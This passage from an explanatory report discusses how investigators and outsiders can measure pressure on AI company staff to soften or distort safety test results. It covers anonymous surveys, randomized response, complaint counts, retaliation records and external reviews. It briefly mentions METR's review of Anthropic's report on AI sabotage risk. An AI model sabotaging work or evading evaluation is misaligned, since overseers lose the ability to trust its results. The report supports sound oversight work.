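- repeat a test because its result was unwelcome
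- lower an incident's severity without new facts
- remove or soften a finding in a report
- sign off on a result before finishing the planned work
- make a result look worse than it was.

Each item needs a follow-up question about what the respondent did and whether they told anyone. The last item matters because some pressure may come from colleagues who want to stop a launch.

Keeping a survey anonymous takes more than leaving out names. AIWI, a nonprofit that works to protect AI employees, has designed a survey for staff at six leading AI companies. AIWI advises them to use a personal device and a private network, makes every question optional, including the one about their employer, and says it records no IP addresses. To exclude impostors, it asks about trivial details that only an insider would know. It promises to collect no metadata, but says elsewhere that it monitors metadata on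 how people complete the survey. A nervous employee might notice the contradiction, so a company that surveys its staff should describe exactly what it records.

The results can also reveal who answered. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025), a survey of the AI community on a different subject, had enough respondents from only three industry employers (30 to 67 each) to publish their results separately. A measurement team of 12 should not break its answers down by job or seniority.

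In a method called randomized response, each person is asked whether they felt pressure and secretly tosses a coin. They answer "yes" if it lands heads and tell the truth if it lands tails, so nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" came from the coin. If 25 of 40 people answer "yes", about 20 of those answers come from the coin. The other five come from the 20 or so people who told the truth, which suggests that about 25% of the team felt pressure. But the coin adds so much noise that the true share could be anything from zero to about 55%, so the method suits a company of thousands better than a team of 40.

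A low response rate causes similar uncertainty. If 24 of the 40 answer an ordinary survey and six of them report pressure, that is 25% of respondents, but the share of the whole team could be anywhere from 15% to 55%, depending on the 16 who did not reply. The investigator should report that range and also ask a few former staff, who have less to fear. A sudden drop in the response rate may be a sign of distrust, though people also ignore surveys because they are busy.

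### Why few complaints can mean two things

If a company receives two complaints of pressure in a year, there may have been four cases, of which staff reported half, or 100, of which they reported 2%. The company can't tell which from the number of complaints alone, so Boeing was right to ask about fear of reporting as well as pressure in its 2016 survey.

Some staff may not know how to complain. *Call on AI Companies*, an open appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, quotes one insider who said of their company's procedures that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Staff who are uneasy asking about the procedures are probably even more uneasy about using them.

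An investigator can compare the complaints with the anonymous survey. If 15 people say in the survey that someone asked them to soften a finding, and none of them complained, fear or distrust explains their silence better than a lack of pressure does. Complaints may rise after a company improves its reporting channel, and executives should not take that as a sign of worse pressure.

Evidence on what persuades people to report comes mostly from those who did. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines whistleblowers from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020, and concludes that reporting programmes work better if they offer anonymity, protection and money. The advice is plausible, but cases of people who reported can't show what stopped others from doing so.

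Finally, the investigator should find out what happened to people who reported unwelcome results, using the records the company keeps of pay, ratings and assignments after each adverse finding. Blind re-grading makes these records more useful. If an evaluator called an incident severe, blind reviewers agreed, and the evaluator's next rating fell for "poor judgment", the manager will find it harder to justify the lower rating.

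### What an outsider can check

A customer, journalist or researcher usually has none of these logs, but can test a released model. If an outsider with a few days and public access gets a higher score than the company reported, the company's elicitation was probably weak, though a lower score shows very little. The comparison is also limited because the company may have changed the model before releasing it, and its safeguards may block the most dangerous tests.

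Outsiders can also check whether a company's argument supports its conclusion. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported this. METR had some non-public material, but readers can look for the same kind of gap in any published report, for example by asking which result would have led the company to the opposite conclusion. They can also compare successive versions of a system card to see what the company changed after the launch.

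Policies on speaking up are easy to compare but reveal little about behaviour. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI only 25% for its speak-up culture, because the company's framework mentions a policy on raising concerns but guarantees neither anonymity nor protection from retaliation. Even at a company with a perfect policy, staff may still be afraid to speak up. OpenAI's framework also lets employees request a summary of test results and of the safety group's recommendation, and an outsider could ask the company how often employees make such requests.

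Public cases of retaliation are just as ambiguous as complaints. The Future of Life Institute (2025) knew of no new public whistleblower or retaliation case at OpenAI between its summer and November reviews. Staff may have had nothing to report, or they may have talked to journalists anonymously, which AIWI says is now far more common than going public. In November 2026 more than two dozen sources described their fears about unreleased models to Mills (2026) for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. That is a large number for such a story, but people can worry about a model without having seen anyone distort a test of it.

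Outsiders who try to survey staff may meet resistance. AIWI says that one AI company sent it a cease-and-desist letter after it canvassed employees about internal whistleblowing channels, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

An outside assessor with a contract can do much more. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage, it asked follow-up questions and obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. As a result, METR and Anthropic both revised their documents several times. The revisions probably made both documents more accurate, but readers see only the final versions unless the assessor publishes what changed.

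Even these assessors may see a damning transcript and be unable to publish it because of confidentiality. All investigators also have to work with small samples. A company that releases four major models a year gives an investigator only four launches to compare, and one unusual launch could account for most of the difference. Interview samples can also be too small. If an assessor interviewed 15 randomly chosen employees, about as many as METR interviewed at Anthropic on a different question, and all of them answered honestly and none mentioned pressure, as many as 18% of the staff could still have felt it.
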